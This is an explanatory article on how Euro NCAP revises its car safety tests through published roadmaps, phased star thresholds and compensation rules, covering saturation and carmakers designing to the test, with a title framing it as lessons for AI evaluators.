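# Euro NCAP's published roadmaps: revising a safety test on a schedule, and what AI evaluators could take from it

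## What Euro NCAP tests and why a fixed test loses its value

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) is an independent organisation that tests new cars sold in Europe and rates their safety from zero to five stars. It published its first results in February 1997 and has since issued more than a thousand ratings. Private buyers, company fleets and insurers use the ratings to compare cars, and carmakers develop new models with them in mind. Euro NCAP changes its tests on a schedule. Every few years it publishes a roadmap that lists the tests it plans to add and when it expects to add them, so carmakers can learn about a requirement long before it affects a rating.

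Euro NCAP was created because European law had been slow to adopt better crash tests. European governments had worked together on crash tests since the early 1970s, and by the mid-1990s they had new procedures for frontal collisions, side collisions and pedestrians struck by the front of a car. Yet according to van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues in *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (2016), the only full-scale crash test that European law required was a head-on collision with a rigid block to check how far the steering column moved. In November 1996 the Swedish road administration, the international federation of motoring clubs (FIA) and a consumer-testing body joined Britain's transport department in a programme to run the new tests and publish the results.

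The first batch covered seven small cars. According to *Euro NCAP crash tests*, a short history by the AA, the British motoring club, the Ford Fiesta did best with three stars out of four, while the Rover 100 earned one star and left the market within months. Carmakers objected that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars, but five months later the Volvo S40 earned them.

Sixteen organisations now support Euro NCAP. Its *Members* page lists bodies from eight national governments and the government of Catalonia, along with motoring clubs, insurers' research centres, a consumer-testing group and the inspection company DEKRA. No carmaker is a member, but carmakers also provide money, in addition to the funds from members and European governments that What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* describes for this not-for-profit body. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection,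 Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), a member, a carmaker or a third party may nominate a model, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests. Carmakers often nominate their own models. A full assessment costs several hundred thousand euros and uses at least six cars, four of which the laboratory destroys in crash tests.

The companies under test pay many of the bills, so the protocol has rules to protect the results from their influence. Euro NCAP picks the best-selling version of the model and, for the basic rating, counts only safety equipment that is standard throughout its area. The cars must come from normal production, and Euro NCAP can take them from a dealer, from the factory or at random from production. No make may go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row. If inspectors suspect that a car contains prototype parts, Euro NCAP orders a retest and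 applies stricter selection rules to the carmaker's next two models.

Carmakers do have the protocol for each test in advance, as Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* page states. The protocol is the detailed published procedure for running and scoring the test, so an engineer knows the speed, the barrier and the dummy before starting to design a new car.

### The legal minimum and the stars

Before a car can be sold in Europe, it must pass type approval, a compulsory pass-or-fail check against legal minimum standards. Euro NCAP's star rating is voluntary and grades cars that have already passed, and Euro NCAP will not begin testing until it has seen the type-approval certificate. A car with no stars is still legal to sell, as RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?* points out. What Car? puts the legal minimum at about one star, but any such equivalence holds only for a particular year because the legal requirements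 and the rating criteria both change.

Euro NCAP's rating loses value when legal requirements catch up with its tests. In October 1998, less than two years after the first results, new European directives on frontal and side impact took effect, drawing on the same government research as Euro NCAP's own tests. To add anything, Euro NCAP had to require more than the law did, so it used a higher speed in the frontal test and later added a collision with a pole. In 2009 it began to reward electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, in the overall rating. It knew that the law would require the system on new models from 2012 and that points for merely fitting it would then be worthless. By 2022, after the EU had revised its General Safety Regulation and made many driver-assistance systems compulsory, Euro NCAP wrote that type approval "has caught up".

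### Four areas, then four stages

At first Euro NCAP published separate ratings for adult occupants and pedestrians, and from 2003 for children. In 2009 it merged them, with a new area for driver assistance, into a single rating of up to five stars. Until 2025 that rating had four parts:

- **Adult occupants.** Crash tests from the front and side, and tests of seats for whiplash, measured how well the car protected the people in it. Euro NCAP later added points for helping rescuers.
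- **Child occupants.** Child dummies rode in the crash tests, and inspectors checked whether common child seats fitted properly.
- **Vulnerable road users.** This area began with pedestrians alone. Laboratories fired dummy heads and legs at the bonnet and bumper. Euro NCAP later added track tests of autonomous emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision, first for pedestrians, then for cyclists and motorcyclists.
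- **Safety assistance.** Points went to seat-belt reminders, speed assistance and stability control, and afterwards to AEB between cars and to systems that keep a car in its lane.

A car needed a minimum score in each area to earn a given number of stars, so a high score in one area could not make up for a low score in another.

The scheme was easy to extend, but each extension made it harder to follow. It also sorted tests partly by who benefits and partly by type of technology, which became awkward once the same sensor could protect a driver, a child and a cyclist. In 2026 Euro NCAP replaced it with four stages that follow the course of an accident, a change that Euro NCAP (2025) called the largest revision since 2009. Safe driving covers the period before any danger arises, including whether the car detects a distracted driver, reads speed limits correctly and has controls that are easy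 to use. Crash avoidance covers emergency braking, lane keeping and protection against pressing the wrong pedal. Crash protection covers the traditional crash tests, with simulations for a wider range of body sizes, and the injuries that the front of a car causes to people outside it. Post-crash safety covers rescue, including whether door handles still work and batteries disconnect.

Each stage has 100 points, and a car's star rating depends largely on its weakest stage, as Euro NCAP (2023) explained when it approved the scheme. Before the regrouping, for example, a soft bonnet and a braking system that detects pedestrians counted in the same area. The bonnet now counts towards crash protection and the braking system towards crash avoidance.

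### Two ways for a high score to mislead

If Euro NCAP had never changed its tests, carmakers would have kept improving their scores until the test reached saturation, with nearly every new car so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguished between them. Euro NCAP was close to saturation by 2007, when so many models had five stars for adult protection that the rating became less informative to buyers each year and journalists lost interest. The good adult scores also drew attention away from pedestrian protection, where progress was much slower. Saturation can return after a revision. In November 2022, shortly before tougher protocols took effect, Euro NCAP (2022) gave five stars to fifteen of the sixteen cars in its latest batch.

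A safety test can saturate because it succeeded in making cars safer. In 2000 the Swedish road administration and Monash University reported that, in collisions between cars, models with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than models with two stars or no rating. Van Ratingen and colleagues, who come from Euro NCAP and its member organisations, cite this result as evidence of the programme's success. It is fair evidence for the early years, when scores were still spread out, but it cannot show that a five-star car of 2007 was as good as its rating suggested.

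Designing to the test means improving a car's performance under test conditions more than its performance in real use. For example, the dummy in the frontal crash test always sits in the same position, so its knees always strike the same small patches of the dashboard. Carmakers generally kept hard objects out of those patches. But accident research showed that real people hit their knees on almost any part of the dashboard within reach, and the untested parts often held dangerous structures, especially around the steering column. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole area and deducting points for hazards anywhere in it.

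Saturation and designing to the test can look identical in a table of results, since both produce high scores. The scores alone are enough to show saturation, but to detect designing to the test, an evaluator needs evidence the carmaker did not prepare for, such as injury records from real crashes or results from a test under altered conditions. An evaluator can respond to real improvement by raising the pass mark or testing for another danger. But if cars have improved mainly in the laboratory, a higher pass mark on the same test may only lead to more improvement in the laboratory.

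### High side-impact scores, many side-impact deaths

Side collisions show how hard it can be to tell which of the two has happened. Euro NCAP ran a trolley-mounted barrier into the side of each car and, from 2000, offered a second test in which the car slid sideways into a pole. Its first roadmap, *Moving Forward* (2009), acknowledged that up to 2008 a significant share of cars had scored close to full points in side impact, while the number of people killed or seriously hurt in such collisions remained high. It added that the barrier test was doing little to improve cars beyond what the law already required.

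The roadmap does not establish that carmakers had tuned their cars to the barrier. It does not count side-impact deaths or compare deaths in high-scoring and low-scoring cars. Most cars on the road were also much older than the cars in the laboratory. In 2017 Euro NCAP put the average age of a European car at over ten years, about two years more than a decade earlier, which implies an average of roughly eight years around 2007. Many people who died in side collisions in 2008 must therefore have been in cars from the 1990s, which did not have any of the improvements made to new models.

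Gaps in the test are another possible explanation. In a side impact, an occupant on the far side can be thrown across the car, and the rating had no test for this before the one Euro NCAP scheduled for 2020. A carmaker could design in good faith for everything the barrier test measured and still leave that occupant exposed. Old cars, missing tests and deliberate tuning could all have contributed, and the published scores are not enough to tell how much each did. The example does show that a near-perfect score was no longer a guide to how much danger remained.

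The same roadmap lists "over-optimization" to the ratings among the programme's weaknesses, and the term covers more than designing to the test. Euro NCAP worried that pursuing stars could draw attention away from roads and driver behaviour, discourage improvements that earned no visible reward, and make cars harder to repair. It also suspected that carmakers had become a more direct audience for the ratings than the buyers they were meant to inform.

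Elsewhere in the document, Euro NCAP wrote that its own frontal test had the side effect of pushing makers of large cars to build them stiffer than small ones. The stiffness protected the people inside, but it could make a collision with a smaller car worse for the people in that car, and Euro NCAP's scores did not include this effect.

A fixed test can also lose its value because car technology changes, regardless of how carmakers respond to the test. By the late 2000s, cars were appearing with systems that prevented crashes, which the old ratings didn't take into account. According to van Ratingen and colleagues, this gap, more than the large number of five-star cars, led Euro NCAP to rebuild its rating scheme in 2009.

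### Four roadmaps and a slower cycle

The new scheme gave Euro NCAP a framework to which it could keep adding tests, and Euro NCAP used roadmaps to tell carmakers what it would add. The first came out in December 2009 and covered 2010 to 2015. Its dates show when Euro NCAP expected each protocol to be ready, but they leave open when the test would begin to count towards the stars. The next, Euro NCAP's *Roadmap 2016-2020* (2015), is dated December 2015 on the organisation's website, although van Ratingen and colleagues place its publication in 2014. The third, *In Pursuit of Vision Zero*, followed in September 2017, and this one gave the years in which new tests should enter the rating. The fourth, *Vision 2030*, appeared in November 2022. Euro NCAP speaks of a five-year rhythm, but the third roadmap came only two or three years after the second.

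An engineer cannot work out from a roadmap alone what a car must score. For the two most recent roadmaps, Euro NCAP later issued a document, the Rating Review, which translated the plans into points, star thresholds and years.

The interval between changes to the tests has grown. Euro NCAP updated its scheme every year at first and moved to every two years in 2016. Euro NCAP (2018) judged that the longer interval had made the rating more stable but conceded that each update had perhaps become larger. From 2026 the interval is three years, to give Euro NCAP more time to develop protocols and equipment and carmakers more time to adapt. Work on the next revision overlaps with the current one. In November 2025, two months before the 2026 protocols took effect, Euro NCAP's Secretary General told crash researchers that preparations for 2029 had begun (van Ratingen, 2025, *Euro NCAP and the New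 Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*).

A new body structure or sensor takes years to develop, so longer notice helps carmakers who want to make safer cars, but it helps those who only want the points just as much. A longer interval between versions of the test also gives scores more time to bunch at the top. Does announcing the next test years ahead keep the test useful, or does it only show carmakers what to tune for?

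## Deciding what to test next and when to announce it

Early notice helps a carmaker more when it comes with more detail. Euro NCAP releases the detail in stages over about three years. Carmakers first learn which dangers it plans to test for, then how many points each test will carry, and only in the last year or so how the laboratory will run each test.

Euro NCAP began setting goals for its latest roadmap in early 2020 and discussed them with carmakers, suppliers, industry associations and research groups, according to its *Vision 2030*. Carmakers can therefore comment on the plan before it is made public. The roadmap spreads twelve milestones over revisions in 2026, 2029 and 2032. Euro NCAP describes this timeline as general guidance that is not "set in stone".

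Driver monitoring shows how a plan becomes a test. It uses a camera or other sensor to check whether the driver is paying attention. In the November 2022 roadmap, Euro NCAP said it wanted systems that worked in more seating positions, recognised phone use and made other safety systems more sensitive when the driver was distracted. An engineer could guess from this that a good camera would be useful, but not what it had to detect. Thirteen months later, Euro NCAP's *Rating Review 2023* (2023) gave driver monitoring 25 of the 100 points for safe driving.

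Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024) gave the definitions. A long distraction is a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. A short distraction is a series of glances that add up to ten seconds within a thirty-second period. To earn points, the system must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones and for people with long beards or face masks. The protocol did not include the rules for the laboratory's spot checks, which were to follow during 2025.

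### How much notice carmakers had

The 2026 scheme took effect in January 2026. Carmakers had the following notice of it:

| Step | Date | Time before the scheme took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | November 2022 | 38 months |
| Board approves points and star thresholds | December 2023 | 25 months |
| First detailed test protocols, version 0.9 | November 2024 | 14 months |
| Overall protocol, version 10.0 | June 2025 | 7 months |
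| Overall protocol, version 10.1 | July 2026 | 6 months after the start |

The date of the first test protocols is less certain than the others. The driver engagement protocol is dated November 2024 on its cover, and the first versions of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2024) and Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2024) are dated December 2024. But Smart Eye, which sells driver-monitoring systems, wrote on 22 October 2024 in *5 Key Updates to Expect from Euro NCAP's 2026 Protocol* (2024) that the full protocol was not yet out, and a later note on the same page puts publication between January and March 2025. A carmaker that relied on public documents therefore had the details for ten to fourteen months. That may be enough time to adjust software, but it is short for a new body structure, so carmakers had to base their larger design decisions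 on the roadmap and the points.

Euro NCAP gave less notice of the newest tests in its 2020 scheme. It announced them in September 2017, 28 months before they were due, and its board agreed the points and thresholds in June 2018, 19 months before. It gave more notice of the tests it had planned earlier. It had already announced a new frontal barrier test and a test of protection on the far side of the car in its previous roadmap, whose 2015 edition came out at least four years before the tests took effect. The *2025 Roadmap* lists that edition as "Revision 1", which probably explains why Euro NCAP staff date the roadmap to 2014.

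The June 2018 decision also set the points for 2022 and 2023, so carmakers had more than three years' notice of that second step. But according to Euro NCAP's *Rating Review 2018* (2018), many of the underlying protocols did not exist yet, and Euro NCAP would have to confirm the points later. Euro NCAP set no points for 2024 and 2025 because it could not predict how the law or communication between vehicles would develop. For similar reasons, the 2023 review stops at 2028. To give longer notice, Euro NCAP has to make commitments it is less sure of keeping.

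### Changes after the start

The rules can still change once a scheme is in force. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2025), version 10.0, sets out how scores combine into stars. Version 10.1, Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), keeps the star thresholds but changes three other rules. Euro NCAP may now withhold a rating if drivers would find a car's warnings or steering interventions unacceptable. A car with a very poor neck result in a rear impact can no longer get five stars. A car also no longer has to recognise the size of its occupants to earn credit for seat belts and airbags that adapt to them.

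Two of these changes are stricter than the rules carmakers had prepared for, though Euro NCAP warned in 2023 that it did not yet know all the drawbacks of the new scheme and might add restrictions. The detailed procedures changed as well. Euro NCAP issued version 1.0 of the frontal collisions protocol in March 2025, version 1.1 that October and version 1.2 in July 2026. A three-year cycle therefore fixes the main content and thresholds, while smaller rules keep changing.

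### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Ratings Group proposes the points and thresholds, and the board of directors approves them. In 2023 the group had fifteen members. Four worked for Euro NCAP, and the others came from member governments, motoring clubs, consumer-testing groups and test laboratories that represent members. André Seeck of BASt, the German government's road research institute, chaired it. No carmaker had a seat. But the group included Euro NCAP's Secretary General and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, Euro NCAP's president when the roadmap came out, so the board's approval may not have been a very independent check.

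Carmakers are closer to the technical work. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, describes the crash tests for 2026 and the plans for 2029 on behalf of Euro NCAP's working groups. One of its seven authors works for Volvo Cars and another for Joyson Safety Systems, a supplier of airbags and seat belts. Companies that take part probably know what is coming before a protocol is public, so the dates in the table may understate the notice some of them had.

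In 2018 Euro NCAP named three considerations for giving points to a new test: how much harm the technology could prevent, how well Euro NCAP expected systems to perform, and whether the test equipment was good enough. The reversing test for pedestrians did well on all three. Euro NCAP cited research by German insurers that found up to 17 per cent of injury collisions between vehicles and pedestrians happened at the rear of the car. It estimated that up to 1,400 pedestrians a year were seriously injured this way across Europe. Some systems could already detect a person behind the car, and insurers had begun work on a test procedure that Euro NCAP could use.

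Other cases were less clear, and the choices suggest that practicality often mattered more than the number of injuries. In 2022 Euro NCAP acknowledged that crashes caused by pressing the wrong pedal were still relatively rare in European statistics. It planned a test for them because older drivers make the mistake more often and Europe's population is ageing, Japan's rating programme had rewarded a countermeasure since 2018, and most cars with AEB would need no significant extra hardware. Euro NCAP considered rain, fog and low sun important, but it could not reproduce them reliably on a test track, so it planned only to look into evidence of how they affect the systems. It also had no test for a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere, because this could not yet be detected effectively.

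Euro NCAP makes a similar check before adopting a new crash-test dummy. It considers whether the dummy moves like a human body, withstands repeated use and gives the same result each time, and whether researchers can estimate the risk of injury from its readings. Meeting these requirements can delay a test for years after crash data shows it is needed. For example, women have a higher risk of whiplash than the ratings indicate, but the first physical prototypes of EvaRID, a rear-impact dummy modelled on an average woman, appeared only in 2025.

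### Does the schedule lead carmakers or follow them?

A date in a roadmap is partly Euro NCAP's forecast of when carmakers will have a technology on sale and ready for testing. In the 2017 roadmap, Euro NCAP said it would introduce driver monitoring in phases, starting with systems already on the market. It describes its role as rewarding innovators and early adopters, and it lets carmakers choose the technical solution.

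At least one company has usually built a system before Euro NCAP gives points for it, which weakens any claim that Euro NCAP brings new safety technology into existence. If the system becomes common after the date in the roadmap, some of that growth might have happened without a test, since Euro NCAP chose the date with the expected growth in mind.

The claim that Euro NCAP speeds up adoption is stronger. A carmaker can develop a braking system for an expensive model and sell it as an option for years. The basic rating counts only standard equipment, so a carmaker that wants the points must fit the system to every car of that model. The rating can therefore push most of the industry to adopt technology that the most advanced company already has. Forecasting what will be tested may also encourage adoption. The supplier Smart Eye told customers what to expect from the 2026 protocol before Euro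 NCAP published it, which suggests that suppliers use the schedule to sell equipment.

In a few cases the test does seem to come before the product. Severe head injuries to pedestrians and cyclists increasingly come from the pillars on either side of the windscreen. Ellway and colleagues report that Euro NCAP fired dummy heads at the pillars of cars that had no protection there, to find out whether a test was feasible. The 2026 scheme gives extra points for that protection. It also gives points for easy-to-use controls, even though many carmakers have replaced buttons with touchscreens. Neither required a new type of sensor, and Euro NCAP has had less success where a technology depends on several industries. It planned to reward communication between vehicles from 2024, but carmakers were waiting for agreement on a technical standard, and the reward was delayed.

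### Ways into the rating

Euro NCAP rarely starts a new area with its hardest test. For assisted driving, in which the car controls speed and steering while the driver supervises, it first planned to explain to buyers what the systems could and could not do, because the first ones would reach the market before a test was ready. In 2020 it introduced a grading for these systems, separate from the star rating because the link to fewer casualties was indirect and many of the systems were optional. From 2026 a car can earn points towards its stars for a good system fitted as standard, and it can lose points for a system that does too little to keep the driver engaged, even if that system is optional. Euro NCAP said it might fully integrate the grading into the star rating once data from real roads confirmed a reduction in crashes.

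Euro NCAP adds other technologies to the rating straight away, but with an undemanding check at first. Its first test for systems that detect a child left in a car, introduced in 2023, accepted indirect methods, which infer from other signs that a child might be present. From 2025, only sensors that detect a living being directly could earn points. Euro NCAP added rollover protection in 2026, assessing it by inspecting the side airbags and using data from the carmaker, without a crash test. Many cars already had the necessary equipment except for a sensor to trigger the airbags in a rollover.

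A third approach is to collect results for some years without scoring them. Euro NCAP is doing this with human body models, which are computer simulations of people that can represent more body types than physical dummies. In 2026 carmakers must submit simulations with an approved model to be eligible for full points in part of the frontal assessment, but the predicted injuries do not affect the score. Euro NCAP plans to score those predictions from 2029, after it has seen how different companies use the models.

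The test of far-side protection shows why such a trial period is useful. When the test entered the rating in 2020, Euro NCAP thought its dummy could reliably measure the risk of chest injury to an occupant thrown across the car. Later results showed that the dummy's ribs are very sensitive to the location and direction of the load. From 2026 the points depend on how far the head travels, and the other measurements serve only as limits. A period without points might have exposed the problem before it affected any ratings.

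### Emergency braking, one situation at a time

AEB shows how a test can grow over a decade. AEB systems were beginning to appear in cars around the time of the first roadmap, and they entered the rating in 2014. Euro NCAP started with a car approaching the back of another car, where the target is large and directly ahead. It then added pedestrians crossing the road. By 2018 the rating also included points for cyclists.

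In its 2017 roadmap, Euro NCAP chose reversing, junctions and head-on collisions as three further situations to test, and it then split them into stages. The 2018 review scheduled tests for 2020 in which a car turns across the path of an oncoming car, turns towards a crossing pedestrian, or reverses towards a pedestrian. The cyclists in the tests also became harder to detect, with some moving faster and others emerging from behind an obstruction. Tests involving motorcycles, traffic crossing at junctions and head-on collisions were due in 2022 but were introduced in 2023.

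Each step gave crash avoidance more weight. In 2018 it accounted for 12 of the 48 points for protecting vulnerable road users, or 25 per cent. The share rose to a third in 2020, and the plan for 2022 and 2023 raised it to 43 per cent. Carmakers could see these shares in mid-2018, so they knew that a soft bonnet alone would earn a smaller share of the points each time.

Euro NCAP had reasons to go slowly. Sensors need a wider view at junctions than when following another car, and each new type of road user requires a dummy target that cameras and radar will recognise. Euro NCAP also wanted each test to be simple enough to repeat exactly. But the simple tests accumulated until there were too many to run in full. For 2026, carmakers predict the results across the standard situations and Euro NCAP verifies them, as van Ratingen explained in 2025. The scheme also adds situations in which a car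 pulls away from a standstill, and robustness variations that change the conditions of the standard tests.

### Making room by dropping tests

The growing list of tests made the programme expensive. In 2022 Euro NCAP adopted what it called a "scrap and build" approach, under which it would try to remove or replace old tests as it added new ones. Removing a test is easiest to justify when the law requires the same thing. Euro NCAP therefore proposed to drop the more basic AEB tests that the EU's revised General Safety Regulation covered and to use the time for more realistic ones.

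Speed assistance, which shows drivers the speed limit and can help them keep to it, is a good example. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), in *Euro NCAP* (2026), noted that the technology has been compulsory on new types of car since 2022. Euro NCAP therefore planned to remove the overlap with the law and reward features the law does not require, such as warnings of local hazards. It also began testing cars over 2,000 kilometres of public roads in several countries to check whether they display the right speed limit.

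Until 2025, Euro NCAP's full-width frontal test drove each car into a rigid wall at 50 km/h. A similar test is now compulsory, so from 2026 Euro NCAP uses a softer barrier at 35 km/h. Ellway and colleagues point out that many injuries happen in less severe crashes, especially to older people. In the slower test, a car that only just meets the United Nations limit of 34 millimetres of rib compression in a small female dummy would earn no points for that measurement. Full points require no more than 18 millimetres.

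A legal requirement does not always make a rating test redundant. The revised United Nations rules on head restraints include a dynamic test for whiplash, but carmakers don't have to use it. Euro NCAP expected few to do so and kept its own test. It simplified that test in 2020, after a comparison with real injuries suggested that fewer measurements would work almost as well. Euro NCAP also kept its side pole test, although it had named it in 2022 as a candidate for review. The pole test was worth 10 points in 2026.

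### What carmakers already know about 2029

The plans for 2029 include both decisions and ideas. One firm decision is to increase the weight of the trolley that represents the other car in the offset frontal crash from 1,400 to 1,550 kilograms. The models Euro NCAP tested weighed an average of 1,453 kilograms from 2012 to 2018 and 1,803 kilograms from 2019 to 2025, but these averages aren't weighted by sales, and the average car on EU roads is about twelve years old. The working group also had to balance two aims, because a heavier trolley encourages carmakers to protect the people in their own cars, while a lighter one leaves more scope to reduce the harm to people in the other car.

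The group plans to introduce a human body model of an average woman, for whom no frontal-crash dummy exists. It is still evaluating a more advanced small female dummy for frontal crashes and the new female dummy for whiplash. It will not introduce any new child dummies or crash tests for children.

Side impact is likely to change more. Ellway and colleagues report very high scores in both the barrier and pole tests, with most cars losing points only for the chest, yet side collisions account for 28 to 38 per cent of serious injuries and deaths in recent data. Euro NCAP described much the same mismatch in 2009. The working group is considering a faster or heavier barrier. It is also considering choosing the side of the car at random and varying the point of impact and seat positions, so that a carmaker could know the type of test years ahead but not the exact crash its car would face.

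Besides crash tests, van Ratingen has listed detection of impaired drivers, automated driving, more testing on public roads and, again, communication between vehicles as topics for 2029. Euro NCAP warned in 2023 that its usual method might not work for communication between vehicles, because the ability to send warnings is of little use until enough other vehicles can receive them.

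## Setting star thresholds and phasing them in

After assigning points to each test, Euro NCAP sets the balance thresholds, which are the minimum scores a car needs in each area for a given number of stars. In both 2018 and 2023, the Ratings Group started from the results of recently tested cars and added projections of how later cars would perform. By 2023, only a few cars had been through the latest tests, so Euro NCAP made several assumptions and warned that it might correct some of the numbers.

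Euro NCAP also wanted carmakers to keep taking part. In the 2023 review, it wrote that the roadmap depended on the industry's engagement, and therefore on the "stability and feasibility" of the requirements. A threshold that hardly any carmaker could reach would not be feasible in this sense, though Euro NCAP did not promise that any particular share of cars would get five stars. To avoid a sudden drop in ratings, it built the 2026 scheme by first regrouping the existing tests and adjusting their points, and only then adding new tests.

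Euro NCAP sometimes sets a threshold so that cars need a particular piece of equipment to reach it. In 2009 safety assistance was worth seven points: three for seat-belt reminders, three for stability control and one for a speed limiter. A car without stability control could score at most four of the seven, or 57 per cent, which was below the five-star threshold of 60 per cent. *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* (van Ratingen, 2008) explains that Euro NCAP chose this threshold so that only cars with stability control as standard could get five stars. In 2018 Euro NCAP did the same with AEB, setting thresholds that would keep cars without it below four stars.

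Before the 2009 scheme began, van Ratingen also applied the planned thresholds to cars that Euro NCAP had already tested, estimating some missing results, such as whiplash scores and how many cars would have stability control. Of 60 cars with five stars for adult protection, 18 would have kept five stars under the 2009 thresholds, four under those for 2010 and none under those for 2012. Yet 90 per cent of the cars tested in 2009 got five stars, according to Euro NCAP (2011). These were different models, and their makers had known the thresholds in advance. Results from older cars could show how demanding the scheme was, but they were a poor forecast of how many new cars would meet it.

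### The weakest area decides

Under the weakest-area rule, a car gets three stars if three of its areas qualify for five and the fourth qualifies only for three.

At first the stars also depended on an average of the four areas, in which adult protection counted for half. By 2016 this had changed. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2016) used the average only to rank the best cars in each class, so the stars depended on the minimum scores alone. The requirements for five stars, in per cent, were:

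| Years | Adult occupants | Child occupants | Pedestrians, later all vulnerable road users | Safety assistance | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 75 | 70 | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| 2010–2011 | 80 | 75 | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| 2012 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 2016–2017 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 50 | none |
| 2018–2019 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 70 | none |
| 2020–2022 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 70 | none |
| 2023–2025 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | none |

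The Audi A4 shows how the early steps affected a real car. In the 2009 results that Euro NCAP (2010) published, it scored 93 per cent for adults, 84 for children, 39 for pedestrians and 71 for safety assistance, which was enough for five stars. With the same scores in 2010, it would have missed the pedestrian threshold by one point and got four stars. In 2012 it would have got three, because four stars then required 50 per cent for pedestrians and its high score for adults could not make up the shortfall.

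Euro NCAP rounds scores down before comparing them with the thresholds, so a score of 79.9 per cent becomes 79 per cent and misses a threshold of 80 per cent.

The thresholds for lower ratings also matter, because a low score in any area can limit a car's overall rating. The child protection score needed for three stars rose from 30 per cent in 2017 to 60 per cent in 2018, while the five-star threshold rose by only five points. A car scoring 45 per cent in child protection could get three stars under the 2017 rules but only one under the 2018 rules.

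### A higher percentage or a harder test

Euro NCAP can make a rating harder to earn by raising the percentage required or by making the test itself harder, so comparing percentages alone can be misleading. The threshold for safety assistance was 60 per cent in 2012 and 50 per cent in 2016, for example, but a car could need more technology to reach the lower figure because Euro NCAP had added AEB and lane-keeping systems to that area in the meantime. MarkLines' *Euro NCAP adds Autonomous Emergency Braking assessment for 2014* (2013) noted that Euro NCAP had also decided to double the area's weight in the average.

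The points for vulnerable road users show both methods at work:

| | 2018–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and leg impact tests | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Crash-avoidance tests | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| Total points | 48 | 54 | 63 |
| Five-star threshold | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Points needed for five stars | 28.8 | 32.4 | 44.1 |

In 2020 Euro NCAP kept the threshold at 60 per cent, although it had originally announced 70 per cent. A car still needed 3.6 more points than before because the test had more points available. In 2023 Euro NCAP added nine points to the test and also raised the percentage, which together increased the requirement by 11.7 points. The nine extra points would have added 5.4 to the requirement at 60 per cent, and the higher percentage added the other 6.3.

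As crash avoidance came to make up a larger share of the points, the five-star threshold became harder to reach without automatic braking. A car that scored 27 of the 36 points in the impact tests needed 15 per cent of the crash-avoidance points to reach the threshold in 2018, 30 per cent in 2020 and 63 per cent in 2023. Until 2022, a car with perfect impact scores and no crash-avoidance points could have met the five-star threshold in this area. From 2023 it would have scored 57 per cent, enough for only three stars.

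A higher percentage is easier for carmakers to plan for than new test situations, since they can compare it with the scores of their current models. But a carmaker that has designed its cars to the test may be able to meet it by tuning them further to the same situations. Adding new situations makes this harder, though Euro NCAP then has to set the threshold with less evidence of how well cars will do.

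### The soft landing

For 2026 Euro NCAP decided on a final threshold of 80 per cent in every stage but lowered it in two of them for the first years. This is the soft landing. The minimum scores for five stars are:

| Stage | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash avoidance | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash protection | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-crash safety | 80 | 80 | 80 |

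Each lower star rating requires ten percentage points less in every stage, so in 2028 a car needs 70 per cent in each for four stars and 40 per cent for one. Euro NCAP published the whole series of thresholds in 2023 and said the starting values were lower to allow enough lead time. It did not explain why only these two stages have lower starting values. They contain much of the new content, including adaptive cruise control, ease of use and unintended acceleration, so carmakers probably had more to change there than in crash protection.

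The 2009 scheme also phased in its star thresholds, with steps in 2010 and 2012. Van Ratingen feared that too dramatic a change would discourage carmakers from entering their cars and would confuse buyers. Euro NCAP also considered applying the final thresholds from the start and softening the change by publishing the old ratings alongside the new ones for a while, but it did not pursue this. Only safety assistance had its final five-star threshold from the first day.

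Carmakers may not meet a later threshold early, even when they have notice of it. Van Ratingen's 2008 paper had already given the pedestrian threshold for 2012 as 60 per cent. In August 2011, when the threshold was still 40, the Audi A6 and the Vauxhall Ampera scored 41 per cent and the Citroën DS5 scored 40, as Autocar's *Euro NCAP tougher in 2012* reported. The best car in that group scored 56. Euro NCAP's *More 5 stars but upcoming tougher requirements* (2011) noted that none of the group would meet the next year's requirement, although the recently tested Ford Focus had shown that much higher scores were possible. A carmaker with a model ready in 2011 gained no extra star by meeting the 2012 threshold. A soft landing gives carmakers time to prepare, but it also lets them work out the minimum they need to do before the next step.

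### Borrowing points from the next stage

The 2026 scheme adds a compensation rule that slightly relaxes the weakest-area rule. A car that falls short in one of the first three stages can make up as many as five points using spare points from a neighbouring stage. Spare points from crash avoidance can go to safe driving, crash protection or both, up to five in total. Points cannot move between safe driving and crash protection, and the rule does not cover post-crash safety. A car can use each spare point only once.

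Euro NCAP introduced the rule mainly to make ratings more stable, since a tiny difference in one test could otherwise lower a car's rating by a star. It also did so because technologies in neighbouring stages can address the same crashes. For example, a system that detects a distracted driver and one that brakes automatically may both prevent the same rear-end collision.

Suppose a car scores 62 in safe driving, 74 in crash avoidance, 85 in crash protection and 85 in post-crash safety. In 2026 it meets all four thresholds and gets five stars. In 2027 five stars require 70 in safe driving and 80 in crash avoidance. The car is eight points short in safe driving and six in crash avoidance, so it gets four stars, which require only 60 and 70. In 2028 even four stars require 70 in safe driving. The car is eight points short, which is more than it may borrow, so it gets three stars.

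With 66 in safe driving, the car would be four points short of four stars in 2028. Its crash-avoidance score is exactly four points above the 70 required in that category, so it can lend those points and the car gets four stars. With 65 in safe driving, the car would need five points but could borrow only four, so it would drop back to three stars. Under this rule, a single point can still decide a star, but at a different score.

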